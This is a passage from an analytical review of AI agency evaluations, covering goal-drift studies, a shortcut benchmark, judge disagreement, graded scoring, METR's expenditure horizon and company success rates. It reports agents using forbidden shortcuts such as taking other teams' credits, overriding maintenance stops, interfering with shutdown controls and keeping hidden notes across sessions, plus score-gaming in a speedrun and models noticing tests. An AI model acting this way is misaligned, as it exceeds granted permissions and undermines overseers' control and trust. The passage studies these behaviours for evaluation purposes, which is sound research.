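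Arike and colleagues advised against using the test to compare future models because the best model was already close to zero drift. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Inherited Goal Drift* that the test had saturated. Newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed almost no drift over 30 quarters of pressure. To separate the models again, the researchers had each one take over a fund from GPT-4o mini, which had drifted for 30 quarters. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning continued the drift. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning usually recognized the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently.

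The takeover changes what the test measures. Menon and colleagues score drift from the fund's current holdings:

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\,\frac{B_{\text{right}} - B_{\text{wrong}}}{B_{\text{total}}}$$

where $B_{\text{right}}$ and $B_{\text{wrong}}$ are the amounts in stocks that suit and oppose the assigned goal. If the fund is fully invested, the score equals the share of money in the wrong stocks. Suppose a model inherits $100 million of the wrong stocks and receives $10 million of new money each quarter. If prices stay constant and it invests all the new money correctly but sells nothing, its drift after ten quarters is still 0.5. In a version of the takeover that included a change of goal, most models behaved in roughly this way. The score then reflects whether a model cleans up its predecessor's decisions, as well as whether it pursues the goal in its own.

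Other results also cast doubt on the takeover score as a general measure of persistence. GPT-5 mini recovered fully only when the system prompt explicitly said that the whole budget, including existing holdings, had to serve the goal. In a hospital simulation where models had to rank patients for treatment, most recovered well from the same kind of takeover. A separate test gave models one goal in the system prompt and the opposite goal in a user's message. Qwen3-235B usually followed the system prompt, yet it was among the models most prone to drift.

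Drift can also reveal what a model values. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a rule to follow over 12 requests and included arguments against it in the code comments. When the rule favoured efficiency and the comments favoured security, GPT-5 mini went from never breaking the rule to breaking it every time by the ninth request. It showed little drift when the two values were swapped. An agent that was just bad at keeping to a goal would have drifted in both cases. A test of persistence therefore needs to run each conflict both ways, since otherwise it may mostly measure how well the assigned goal matches the model's preferences.

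The newest models in these drift studies date from 2025. No published study appears to have run either test on the leading models of late 2026.

### Seven jobs with a shortcut

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, May 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether models take useful shortcuts that break the rules. An agent works at a command line in a simulated workplace with policies, logs and tools. It has to finish a job, and can do so either the official way or by a shortcut that the instructions never mention.

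| Job | Official route | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Get a financial report through an audit | Correct the records and run the official check | Draw on a restricted reserve |
| Keep a cloud service running within budget | Reduce usage and request an extension | Take another team's credits without approval |
| Submit a computing job before a deadline | Use the assigned account and request priority | Use an account with greater privileges |
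| Continue a software release during maintenance | Pause when maintenance requires it | Override the maintenance stop |
| Preserve a training run before a cost cut-off | Save the work and request more time | Interfere with the shutdown controls |
| Submit an analysis before a machine is retired | Request more time and use the official submission tool | Interfere with the machine's retirement |
| Answer support requests and hand over to the next shift | Use the approved handover system | Keep hidden notes for later sessions |

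Ten models attempted every job three times under each of eight matched conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs, or 210 per condition. Software checked the final state of the environment to see whether the agent had finished the job and whether it had used the shortcut. Agents used the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). In the table below, the counts for the baseline and the blocked route are published, and the others are calculated from the published differences and the total.

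| Condition | Rule on the shortcut | Runs with the shortcut | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Forbidden | 4 | 1.9% |
| Monitoring | Forbidden | 6 | 2.9% |
| Vague rule | Unclear | 14 | 6.7% |
| Critical stakes | Forbidden | 4 | 1.9% |
| Critical stakes and a threat to survival | Forbidden | 3 | 1.4% |
| Permission | Permitted | 17 | 8.1% |
| Permission, but the shortcut is useless | Permitted | 1 | 0.5% |
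| Official route blocked | Forbidden | 37 | 17.6% |

The overall rate of 5.1% includes conditions that allowed the shortcut, which account for 18 of the 86 cases. Agents took the shortcut in only 17 of 840 runs (2.0%) where the rules clearly forbade it and the official route was open. Blocking the official route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points over the baseline, far more than any other change.

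Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 57 of the 86 cases (66.3%). Their rates were 17.3% and 16.7%, compared with 2.2% for the other eight models combined. Three of the seven jobs (the cloud budget, the software release and the retiring machine) produced 84.9% of the cases. When Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues resampled the jobs to allow for this concentration, the estimated gap between the Gemini models and the rest was 14.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 5 to 27.

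Agents completed the task in 98.9% of valid runs when the official route was open, so the benchmark is saturated as a test of ability. The shortcuts still reveal large differences between models that can all complete the task.

### What permission and usefulness isolate

The shortcut is equally useful in the baseline and permission conditions, so comparing them isolates the effect of the rule. Permission raised the rate of shortcut use from 1.9% to 8.1%, so the rule deterred some agents. Most agents did not use the shortcut even when it was allowed, presumably because the official route also worked.

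Comparing the two permission conditions isolates the effect of the shortcut's usefulness. Removing the shortcut's benefit reduced its use from 8.1% to 0.5%. Use should have fallen much less if agents had been trying every available tool, or if the shortcut had caught their attention for some other reason. The drop is the benchmark's best evidence that agents chose the shortcut as a means to finish the job.

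However, that comparison applies only to permitted shortcuts. The benchmark has no condition with a shortcut that is both forbidden and useless, so it can't measure how much usefulness matters when a shortcut is forbidden. The blocked route provides indirect evidence, because it makes the shortcut necessary as well as useful.

The transcripts support the same interpretation. Three AI models audited the 86 cases and found that in 83 of them the agent had clearly taken a shortcut to try to complete the job. In 74 of those 83, the agent had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened a policy or another document that set out the limits. The audit also found three likely scoring errors, including two cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had explicitly declined to tamper with the controls.

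### What zero cases can rule out

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never used the shortcut in their 168 runs, but at 95% confidence this rules out only true rates above about 1.8%, averaged over all eight conditions. Each model had only 21 runs with the official route blocked, so the true rate in that situation could still be as high as about 13%.

### Written plans and disagreement between judges

InstrumentalEval also tests for instrumental behaviour, but the models write replies and take no actions. Its 76 prompts fall into six categories, including avoiding shutdown and hiding unwanted behaviour. A judge model scores each reply from 0 to 1, and 0.5 or more counts as instrumental behaviour.

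*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, October 2026) applied it to 16 checkpoints (saved versions) of the open model OLMo-3-7B-Think to test whether reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers makes such replies more common. With GPT-4o as the main judge, the rate was 25.0% after the model had learned from example answers and 38.2% after training on preferences between answers. It peaked at 46.1% early in reinforcement learning and fell to 11.8% in the final version. Between the version trained on example answers and the final one, 13 prompts changed from positive to negative and three changed the other way. A larger OLMo-3 model's rate also fell, from 35.5% to 22.4%.

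A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored the same replies. The two judges agreed on 68.75% of them on average, and on 88.2% for the final version. Alparslan and colleagues cite the 88.2% as evidence of the decline, but that figure follows almost exactly from GPT-4o's own scores.

| Checkpoint | Positive according to GPT-4o | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|---|
| After learning from examples | 25.0% | 75.0% |
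| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 55.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 77.6% |
| Final version | 11.8% | 88.2% |

In each row the two percentages add up to about 100. That would happen if Gemini rejected nearly every reply, because the judges would then agree about as often as GPT-4o rejected one. The scores for the final version fit this explanation, since GPT-4o's average score and the average gap between the judges' scores were both 0.224, as they would be if Gemini had given nearly every reply a zero. A measure that corrects for chance agreement, such as Cohen's kappa, would then be close to zero.

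The second judge's results therefore don't confirm the rise and fall, or perhaps even that the replies were instrumental. Alparslan and colleagues recommend having people check a sample, which would show whether GPT-4o flagged too many replies or Gemini too few. They also limited replies to 1,024 tokens, which may be another problem. A reasoning model can use that many before reaching its answer, so if the later checkpoints reasoned for longer, the judges may have seen fewer complete plans.

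### Whether stronger temptation measures the same tendency

Pressure makes rare behaviour easier to observe. In *Instrumental Choices*, blocking the official route multiplied the odds of using the shortcut by about 11. If that factor were the same for every model, a model that breaks a rule in 0.1% of ordinary runs would do so in about 1.1% of runs under pressure. A tester would then need about 270 runs, instead of 3,000, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Models would also rank in the same order with and without pressure.

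The objection to strong temptation is that when the official route is blocked, an agent can't finish the job without breaking the rule. Taking the shortcut may therefore show only which of two instructions the agent puts first, or that it doesn't think it is allowed to report failure. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested this on the two Gemini models and the three jobs with the most shortcuts. With the route blocked, the models used the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Each of three changes reduced this to 4 of 18: a general reminder to report obstacles, the specific rule in the instructions, and an official way to report the obstacle that counted as completing the job.

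Much of the behaviour under pressure therefore depended on what the models took to be an acceptable outcome, though some runs still ended in a shortcut after a clear reminder. The remedies also seemed to work differently on the two models. The general reminder reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's cases from seven in nine runs to none, but Gemini 3 Flash's only from six to four. These samples are tiny, but they are a reason to doubt that a change in pressure multiplies every model's odds by the same factor.

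Tests of shutdown resistance had a similar problem, since an agent that breaks an unclear rule may have misunderstood it. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that early experiments reported high rates of sabotage, but a later analysis traced much of it to ambiguous instructions. In their own benchmark, a vague rule more than tripled the rate of shortcuts.

Role-play is a more serious concern for InstrumentalEval. One of its prompts puts the model in charge of a climate conference that sceptics may disrupt, and asks whether it would consider subtle ways of handling them, including steps that people might not notice. A model that answers with a devious plan may be writing the story that the prompt seems to request. Alparslan and colleagues found that differences in prompt framing explained about 15% of the variation in scores. This doesn't show how much of the remaining variation reflects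 what the model would do with real tools.

*Instrumental Choices* gives some evidence that models don't take shortcuts just to act out a drama. A model doing that should respond to dramatic language, but neither critical stakes nor a threat to survival raised the rate of shortcuts. Changes to the practical situation had much larger effects. A model could still be playing the part of a practical employee, however.

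It is harder to rule out that models recognized the test, which could have raised or lowered the rate of shortcuts. A model that suspects a safety test may behave unusually well, while one that thinks the workplace is fake may see no harm in breaking its rules. A search of the readable transcripts found 11 runs in which a model clearly referred to being evaluated or tested, and one of these ended with a shortcut. But the search couldn't detect unexpressed suspicions, and it didn't cover encrypted reasoning. Telling the agents that someone was monitoring them made no clear difference, with six cases against four.

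The most direct check would be whether the models rank in the same order at the baseline and under pressure. The published runs can't show this, because the baseline produced only four cases among ten models. A follow-up could raise the temptation gradually by making the official route take an extra hour, then a day, and finally blocking it. Every condition would need the same clear rule and an accepted way to report failure. If the models kept roughly the same order throughout, the blocked-route condition would probably measure the ordinary tendency at a higher intensity. It would mainly measure how models handle conflicting instructions if the order changed only when the job became impossible.

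## Partial credit, repeated trials and transcripts

Longer tasks, distractors and forbidden shortcuts require building new environments. An evaluator can also learn more from existing tasks by grading how far a model got or how well it did the work, running each task several times, or reading the transcripts.

### Milestones, rubrics and continuous outcomes

Suppose an agent has to repair a broken website. A pass-fail test checks only whether the site works at the end. An evaluator can get a finer score by giving partial credit for milestones, such as finding the faulty setting and correcting it. A person or an AI judge can also grade the work against a rubric, which is a list of criteria. If the outcome is a quantity, such as page load time, the evaluator can use that number as the score.

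Checking milestones with software often takes little effort, but milestones are based on a particular route to the goal. An agent that restores the site from yesterday's backup never finds the faulty setting, so it loses marks even though its solution may be better. Milestones can also reward mistakes. In the grid experiments of Arghal and colleagues, a milestone for picking up the key would have given the agent credit even when there was no door to open.

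Milestones are fair only if every route to the goal passes through them. To find unfair milestones, evaluators can look for successful runs that missed one. Giving full marks to every successful run solves only part of the problem, because an agent that nearly succeeds by an unusual route still gets less credit than one that nearly succeeds by the expected route.

A rubric can credit any route to the goal, but the score depends on the judge, and InstrumentalEval's two judges disagreed on nearly a third of the replies. Scoring a continuous outcome also credits any route and doesn't depend on a judge, but few goals have a number that improves steadily as the work gets better.

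### The graded response model

Item response theory can handle grades as well as passes and failures. In the graded response model, which the psychologist Fumiko Samejima published in 1969, each grade above zero has its own difficulty:

$$P(Y \geq k \mid \theta) = \sigma(a(\theta - b_k))$$

Here $Y$ is the grade, and $b_k$ is the ability at which a model has an even chance of reaching grade $k$ or higher. The chance of getting exactly grade $k$ is the chance of reaching $k$ minus the chance of reaching $k+1$. Suppose a task has a discrimination of 1.5, two milestones with difficulties of −2 and −1, and full success with a difficulty of 0. A model with ability −1 reaches the first milestone 82% of the time, the second 50% and full success 18%, so it stops at the first milestone 32% of the time.

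The information from a graded task adds up over the possible grades:

$$I(\theta) = \sum_k \frac{P_k'(\theta)^2}{P_k(\theta)}$$

where $P_k$ is the chance of getting exactly grade $k$. The table applies this formula to the same task with three kinds of scoring.

| Scoring | Information about a model 2 units below full success | Information about a model 3 units above full success |
|---|---|---|
| Pass-fail | 0.10 | 0.02 |
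| Two milestones before full success, at −2 and −1 | 0.63 | 0.02 |
| Two grades beyond full success, at 2 and 3 | 0.10 | 0.63 |

The milestones provide six times as much information about the weak model but add almost nothing about the strong one, which nearly always reaches them. Partial credit for unfinished work therefore can't make a saturated test informative again, but it does make a harder replacement more useful, because the evaluator can still distinguish between models that all fail. To learn more from a saturated test, the evaluator has to grade the successes, for example by quality, speed or cost.

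The graded response model assumes that one ability determines every grade, which may be wrong, since making a website work takes different skills from making it fast. On SkillHorizon's largest tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash had full success more often than GPT-5.6 Sol but achieved fewer of the smaller goals. A single ability can't produce this reversal, because higher ability in the graded response model raises the chance of reaching every grade. Making progress on a large task and finishing it appear to depend on partly different abilities.

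### Scores when every model misses the target

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard of accuracy as efficiently as possible. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 autonomous runs by 18 AI models on a version of the contest about optimizers, the rules that adjust a network during training. No model matched the human record, so every model would have scored zero on a pass-fail test that required matching it. Prime Intellect instead measured how much of the gap to the record each model closed. The table shows six of the models, and its 24-hour figures are calculated from the published results.

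| Model | Gap closed by best result | Agent time | Gap closed after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 82% | 8.7 days | 41% |
| Opus 5 | 54% | 2.9 days | 36% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 3.0 days | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36% | 6.1 days | 19% |
| Sonnet 5 | 27% | 2.0 days | 25% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 1.1 days | 8% |

The continuous score separates models that pass-fail scoring would leave tied, but some of the spread comes from unequal running times. Fable 5 leads Opus 5 by 28 points in the final results but led by only 5 after 24 hours. Sonnet 5 was ahead of Opus 4.8 after a day but had fallen behind by the end. An agency test should arguably measure whether a model can keep finding improvements for a week, but a fair comparison needs every model to have the same opportunity to do so. Some models in the full list were still running when the company published these results.

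Continuous scores are also more precise than pass/fail scores. If a model's scores are normally distributed across runs, recording only whether each run reached a target keeps 64% of the information about the average score when half the runs reach it, but only 12% when 98% do. At 98%, the evaluator needs about eight times as many runs to match the precision of continuous scores.

### METR's expenditure horizon

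METR (July 2026) used the original timed speedrun to illustrate its expenditure horizon, the budget at which money spent on a human and on an AI agent yields equal improvement. The agent is better value below that budget and the human above it.

The calculation needs an estimate of how much humans achieve per dollar. Two leading contributors estimated that six of their improvements had taken about 140 hours in total and made training 9.8% faster. METR combined this with an AI judge's estimates for other contributions and arrived at about 16 hours of work per 1% gain in speed, or $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then gave six models one long run each, starting from a March 2026 record of under 86 seconds, with up to $10,000 for model use and computing. If an agent has made training 1.32% faster after spending $3,300, a human with the same budget would have done equally well, so the agent's expenditure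 horizon is $3,300.

That was the horizon for Opus 4.8, the highest of the six. GPT-5.5's was $2,300, and the lowest nonzero horizon was $600. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero, because their apparent gains disappeared when METR timed their solutions again. An agent that keeps the best of many noisy results will seem to make progress even if none of its changes work. For example, if timing errors have a standard deviation of 0.2%, the best of 100 worthless changes will look about 0.5% faster on average.

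The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Increasing the assumed cost tenfold raises Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold. METR considers the order of the two models roughly stable, but GPT-5.5 is ahead in the first row. Each model had only one run, so the difference between $3,300 and $2,300 is also weak evidence about which model is better.

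According to METR, agents fall behind at larger budgets because they can find only certain kinds of improvement. Once an agent has found the easy ones, it mostly finds the same ones when run again. If future agents keep up with humans at every budget, the two curves will never cross, so the expenditure horizon will be undefined. METR would then report what agents achieve per dollar, which has no such limit.

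The expenditure horizon shows what a model can achieve when it is prompted to continue, but not how well it persists on its own, which is an important part of agency. Agents often declare themselves finished before trying very hard, so METR's software prompts them to keep working until they reach a large token limit.

The agents also found ways to improve their scores without doing useful work. GPT-5.5 froze part of the network's training when it came within about 0.001 of the target, which the contest's maintainer would reject as too brittle. The maintainer would have accepted roughly 70% of the two best models' ideas, but the acceptable ideas produced only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. An evaluator who uses a continuous outcome may therefore still need a rubric to decide which gains count.

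The horizons probably understate what the best current models can do. The Decoder notes that METR did not test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. In the optimizer contest, Fable 5 closed five times as much of the gap as GPT-5.5 did in the first 24 hours.

### Requiring success every time

Many tasks have no useful grades between failure and success, but an evaluator can still run them more than once. If a model has to succeed in eight tries out of eight, and the tries are independent, success rates of 97% and 99% become

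$$0.97^8 \approx 78\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.99^8 \approx 92\%$$

The stricter rule widens the gap from 2 points (97% and 99%) to 14 (78% and 92%), but much of this is only a change of scale, because the uncertainty grows too. By the usual statistical standard, separating 78% from 92% takes about 98 tasks and 780 tries per model, while separating 97% from 99% takes about 765 tasks tried once each. With the stricter rule, the evaluator has hundreds fewer tasks to write but needs just as many runs.

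Duan and colleagues cite an upper-bound estimate of over $8,000 for running one agent once through the full SWE-bench with a limit of $4 per task. Eight runs could therefore cost more than $64,000.

Repeated trials do provide new information about how a model's failures are distributed. Suppose two models both have an average success rate of 97%.

| Failures | One try | Eight successes in eight tries | At least one success in eight tries |
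|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely on every task | 97% | 78% | nearly 100% |
| Always on the same 3% of tasks | 97% | 97% | 97% |

An evaluator who runs each task once can't tell these models apart, however many tasks there are.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 544 questions that people find easy, grouped into 136 families of four close variants. One shows a row of coffee mugs and asks how many have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

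The rule separated weaker models even more. For 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, scores ranged from 98.5% to 100% when one success in four was enough, but from 18.6% to 92.4% when the models had to succeed consistently. Some of the drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time has only an 89% chance of being right four times in a row if the tries are independent.

The new headroom is mainly in vision. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the remaining wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped far less with visual questions than with text and symbolic ones. Kelly and colleagues limited the test to questions that a model answers in one turn so that the results would not depend on tools or scaffolds, which means the test provides evidence about consistency in general rather than about agency.

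The failure rates are probably higher than for easy questions in general, because each family started from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. To keep the test up to date, Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* invites the public to submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong. Adding these questions would preserve headroom, but it would also make the test increasingly a collection of known weaknesses.

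### Whether reliability is the same trait as ability

In the basic IRT model, an AI system's chance of passing a task depends only on its ability and the task's properties, so passing less reliably counts as being less able.

Models can rank in opposite orders on ability and reliability. Suppose one model always passes nine tasks in ten and always fails the tenth, while another has a 90% chance of passing any task on each try. Both average 90% on a single try. If a task counts as passed only when all eight of eight tries succeed, which measures reliability, the first model scores 90% and the second 43%. If one success in eight is enough, which measures ability, the first still scores 90% and the second nearly 100%.

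Which model is better depends on whether someone can check the work. A company that runs automatic tests on every program can let the second model try again until it succeeds. If nobody can detect a mistake before it does harm, the first model is safer, as long as its users know which tasks it can't do.

Inconsistent success does not necessarily indicate weak goal-directedness, because a model can pursue a goal with full effort and still make an occasional arithmetic error. Failed transcripts can help distinguish a lack of persistence from such errors. If a model usually fails by stopping early with part of its budget unused, it probably lacks persistence. If it works to the end and makes a different small error each time, the consistency score mostly reflects accuracy. Using an 80% time horizon instead of a 50% one leaves the same ambiguity, since a model can miss the higher standard for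 either reason.

### Predicting ability from correct solutions

Transcripts of successful runs can also differ. One agent may solve a task directly while another succeeds after several wrong turns. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* tests whether such differences reveal how well a model would do on harder tasks. It simulates saturation using models and benchmarks from the past:

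1. Group models by the half-year of their release, usually eight to a group. Treat one group as known and the next as new.
2. Call a task saturated if the three strongest known models all solve it, and draw a sample of up to 100 such tasks in each subject.
3. Use the remaining, harder tasks to estimate each new model's ability with item response theory.
4. Predict that ability using only the new model's correct solutions to the saturated tasks, and compare the prediction with the estimate from step 3.

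The prediction methods take only correct solutions as input, so they can't use a model's failures. The main results cover 16 new models from late 2025 and early 2026, tested on science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity tasks. The coding and cybersecurity tasks require agents to use tools.

In the most successful method, pairwise judging, an AI judge reads two correct solutions to the same task and decides which came from the more capable model. It sees each pair in both orders, in case it favours one position. The researchers convert its choices into log-odds and use pairs of models of known ability to estimate how the log-odds depend on the difference in ability. Suppose each unit of difference adds 0.8 to the log-odds, and the judge prefers a new model to a known one in 60 of 80 comparisons. The method adds one to each count to avoid infinite odds, so the log-odds are $\log(61/21)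 = 1.07$, which places the new model $1.07/0.8 = 1.3$ units above the known one. The final prediction combines these estimates over all the known models and benchmarks, and moves the result slightly towards the known models' average.

The table compares this with the other methods. Its last column is the square root of the average squared error, in units of ability.

| Method | Average squared error | Typical error |
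|---|---|---|
| Assume the average ability of the known models | 1.37 | 1.2 |
| Measure length, tool calls and types of wording | 0.86 | 0.9 |
| Convert the text to a list of numbers with an embedding model | 1.01 | 1.0 |
| Have a judge rate each solution from 1 to 10 | 1.01 | 1.0 |
| Pairwise judging | 0.26 | 0.5 |

Pairwise judging cuts the squared error to about a fifth of that in the first row, which represents what an evaluator could infer from saturated scores alone. The typical error falls by a little more than half. Judging each new group of models costs roughly $55 to $105, far less than writing a new benchmark.

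The baseline in the first row is easy to beat because it assumes that new models are no better on average than the previous group. By the study's overall estimates, average coding ability rose by about one unit between late 2025 and early 2026. That rise alone would account for about 1.0 of the baseline's squared error of 1.64 on the early 2026 coding models. A baseline that projected recent progress would have been harder to beat.

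Pairwise judging distinguished models better when their abilities were far apart than when they were close. The abilities of the late 2025 coding models had a variance of about 0.6, and pairwise judging predicted them with a squared error of 0.17, so it clearly separated strong models from weak ones. The early 2026 coding models had a variance of only about 0.1, and the squared error was 0.11. An evaluator who knew that group's average and assigned it to every model would have done about as well. The study did not test direct comparisons between two new models, which might better separate models of similar ability.

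The simulated saturation was also incomplete, because weaker models still failed some of the tasks classed as saturated. When the researchers kept only tasks that every known and new model solved, the squared error of pairwise judging rose from 19% to 49% of the baseline's. The figure was still only 19% in coding, but pairwise judging no longer beat the baseline in science. Even with the looser definition, pairwise judging was significantly better than the baseline only in coding and cybersecurity. This may be because agents take many actions on coding and cybersecurity tasks, so correct solutions can differ more than short answers to science questions, but the subject matter could also explain the result.

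Much of the useful evidence was in the models' written reasoning. Removing that reasoning raised the squared error in coding from 0.18 to 0.62. Developers of closed models usually hide it, but in a separate coding test, pairwise judging still beat the baseline on all six closed models, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Whether judges detect ability or style

The method failed badly for the study's five models trained to reason at length, the first of which date from early 2025. Judges from late 2024 compared these models' correct mathematics solutions with those of earlier models, and the resulting predictions were 2.1 to 3.0 units too low for all five. The average squared error was 6.20, compared with 0.24 for the three non-reasoning models released in the same period. Hiding the reasoning text reduced the error only to 3.37, so the judges' reaction to long reasoning can't be the whole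 explanation.

An evaluator relying on saturated tests at that moment would have missed a large jump in ability. More data doesn't necessarily prevent such mistakes. In one mathematics comparison, predictions got worse as the judge read more solutions, which suggests that the judge was consistently biased.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* gives an example of how style can influence a judge. Two models correctly answered a question about a quantum system. GPT-OSS-20B gave a short answer based on a standard result, while GLM-5.2 wrote out a derivation. The judge preferred GLM-5.2's answer regardless of which answer it saw first and praised its rigour, but missed a mistake in the derivation, which gave the sum of two squared values as 1 instead of 2. GLM-5.2 was the more capable model, but the judge preferred its answer because it included a derivation, whether or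 not the derivation was correct.

Predictions based on length, hedging words and similar counts were much less accurate than pairwise judging, so simple features of style don't explain the results. But a judge may respond to subtler features, such as an organized proof or a confident plan. These can predict ability as long as stronger models tend to write that way. They stop being useful if a developer trains a weak model to imitate them, or if a new kind of strong model writes differently.

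An evaluator could test for this by having another model rewrite each solution in a common style while keeping the same steps and mistakes. If the judge still preferred the same solutions, its preferences would probably depend on the quality of the work. The evaluator could also insert errors into well-written solutions, leaving the final answers correct, and see whether the judge notices.

A judge that can detect ability from transcripts may still miss agency. Coding and cybersecurity transcripts predicted models' mathematics and science abilities about as well as mathematics and science transcripts did, so the judge was probably responding to general capability. To assess persistence, an evaluator would need to look for specific behaviour, such as how often an agent returns to a dead end or how many measurements it takes before acting.

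Saturated tasks may show little of how models recover from setbacks, because a model that solves a task at the first attempt has none to overcome. The most useful transcripts would come from tasks that every model eventually completes after something goes wrong, such as a tool failing once. The evaluator could then compare what each model did after the failure, provided the tool failed in the same way for all of them.

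## Records of real work compared with test scales

Most of the evidence for the repairs so far compares one test with another. The pairwise judges, for example, had to predict scores on harder benchmarks. Records of ordinary work provide a check that doesn't depend on another test. If a rescaled score measures agency, models with higher scores should get further without help on real jobs. A score that doesn't predict this is hard to defend as a measure of agency, even if it separates the models well.

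Google's Gemini 4 Argon shows why it is useful to compare test scores with records of real work. According to iDNES.cz's *Gemini 4 míří k uživatelům. Uvnitř Googlu ale budí pochybnosti a rozpaky*, the model scored near the top of published benchmarks, but some Google employees told Bloomberg they doubted its scores matched what it could do, especially in coding. Other employees thought Google had already caught up with its rivals. A systematic record of the model's work would be better evidence than either group's impressions.

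Real work also supplies ready-made long tasks. Joel Becker of METR warned in a talk summarized by AI Engineer that long tasks will become hard to build and check quickly enough if horizons keep doubling.

### OpenAI's internal success rates

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated how often the company's coding agents completed research tasks on their own. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

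Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Two figures in the table come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), published by the Russian site iXBT.

| Kind of work | Unaided success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
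| Writing code for the systems that serve models | 25% |

The odds of success were about 11 times higher for monitoring than for serving code. In October, the odds were only 1.6 times higher for two-to-four-hour tasks than for four-to-eight-hour tasks. At that rate, a task would have to become about 39 times longer to reduce the odds 11-fold. Task length may still explain some of the difference between monitoring and serving code, if monitoring tasks tend to be short.

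OpenAI explained how it judged success in its earlier *Research acceleration* (September 2026). An AI agent classified the outcomes, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a human would need. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which can greatly affect the success rate. If 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are uncertain, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The classifier may also count some failures as successes. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

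The September report also showed that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. If that was still true in October, when agents finished 35% of such tasks unaided, they finished more than 70% when people could step in. A test of agency should predict the unaided rate, though a manager planning a project may care more about the rate with help.

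### How Naam arrives at 33 and 41

Google's published conclusion is more cautious than OpenAI's. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant acceleration of Google's AI research and development as a whole, although AI has automated some parts, in which people remain involved. When Google released Argon, it also published a chart of success by task length, similar to OpenAI's but covering a single period.

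The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, used the two companies' charts to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work. His comparison has four steps:

1. Among models that METR has tested, an increase of about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index goes with a doubling of the 80% time horizon.
2. This rule gives an expected 80% horizon for a company's current model, based on its index score.
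3. The company's own records show the length of task at which its agents actually succeed 80% of the time. Naam puts this at about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI.
4. Dividing the expected horizon by the recorded one gives a ratio of 41 for Google and 33 for OpenAI.

Multiplying back gives expected horizons of about 6 hours for Google and 9 hours for OpenAI. Both are extrapolations, because the longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam uses is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. If the index overstates how a model would do on METR's tasks by five points, the true ratio is half as large.

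Naam's figure of 16 minutes is higher than OpenAI's data alone would suggest, because he adjusted for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faulty tools. Such requests have a large effect when the standard is 80% success. Suppose one request in ten fails whatever the agent does. The agent must then succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Given how quickly OpenAI's success rate fell with task length in October, that would reduce the 80% horizon to just over a third of its length. If one request in five is bound to fail, there is no 80% horizon. Naam says that uncertainty about this adjustment doesn't change his overall conclusions, but he describes only the OpenAI figure as adjusted.

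### What else could produce the gap

An hour on METR's scale may not equal an hour on OpenAI's. Naam points out that METR's times reflect a generally skilled programmer, and that an expert in the field might be as much as ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the company's systems, a full tenfold correction would reduce the ratios to about 3 and 4. That correction may be too large, since Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) say in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that the people they timed had relevant expertise. METR's times also have errors, including the possible 2.3-fold error that ErnestScribbler calculated. Multiplying these corrections would count some of the same error twice, because differences in expertise are one reason people's times differ.

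The two sources also define success differently. METR's tasks have fixed instructions and mostly automatic scoring. Lee observes that in a workplace, it may be unclear what needs doing, the goal may change partway through, and people may disagree about whether the result is good. An agent that does exactly what a researcher first asked for could therefore count as a failure in OpenAI's records if the researcher later changed their mind.

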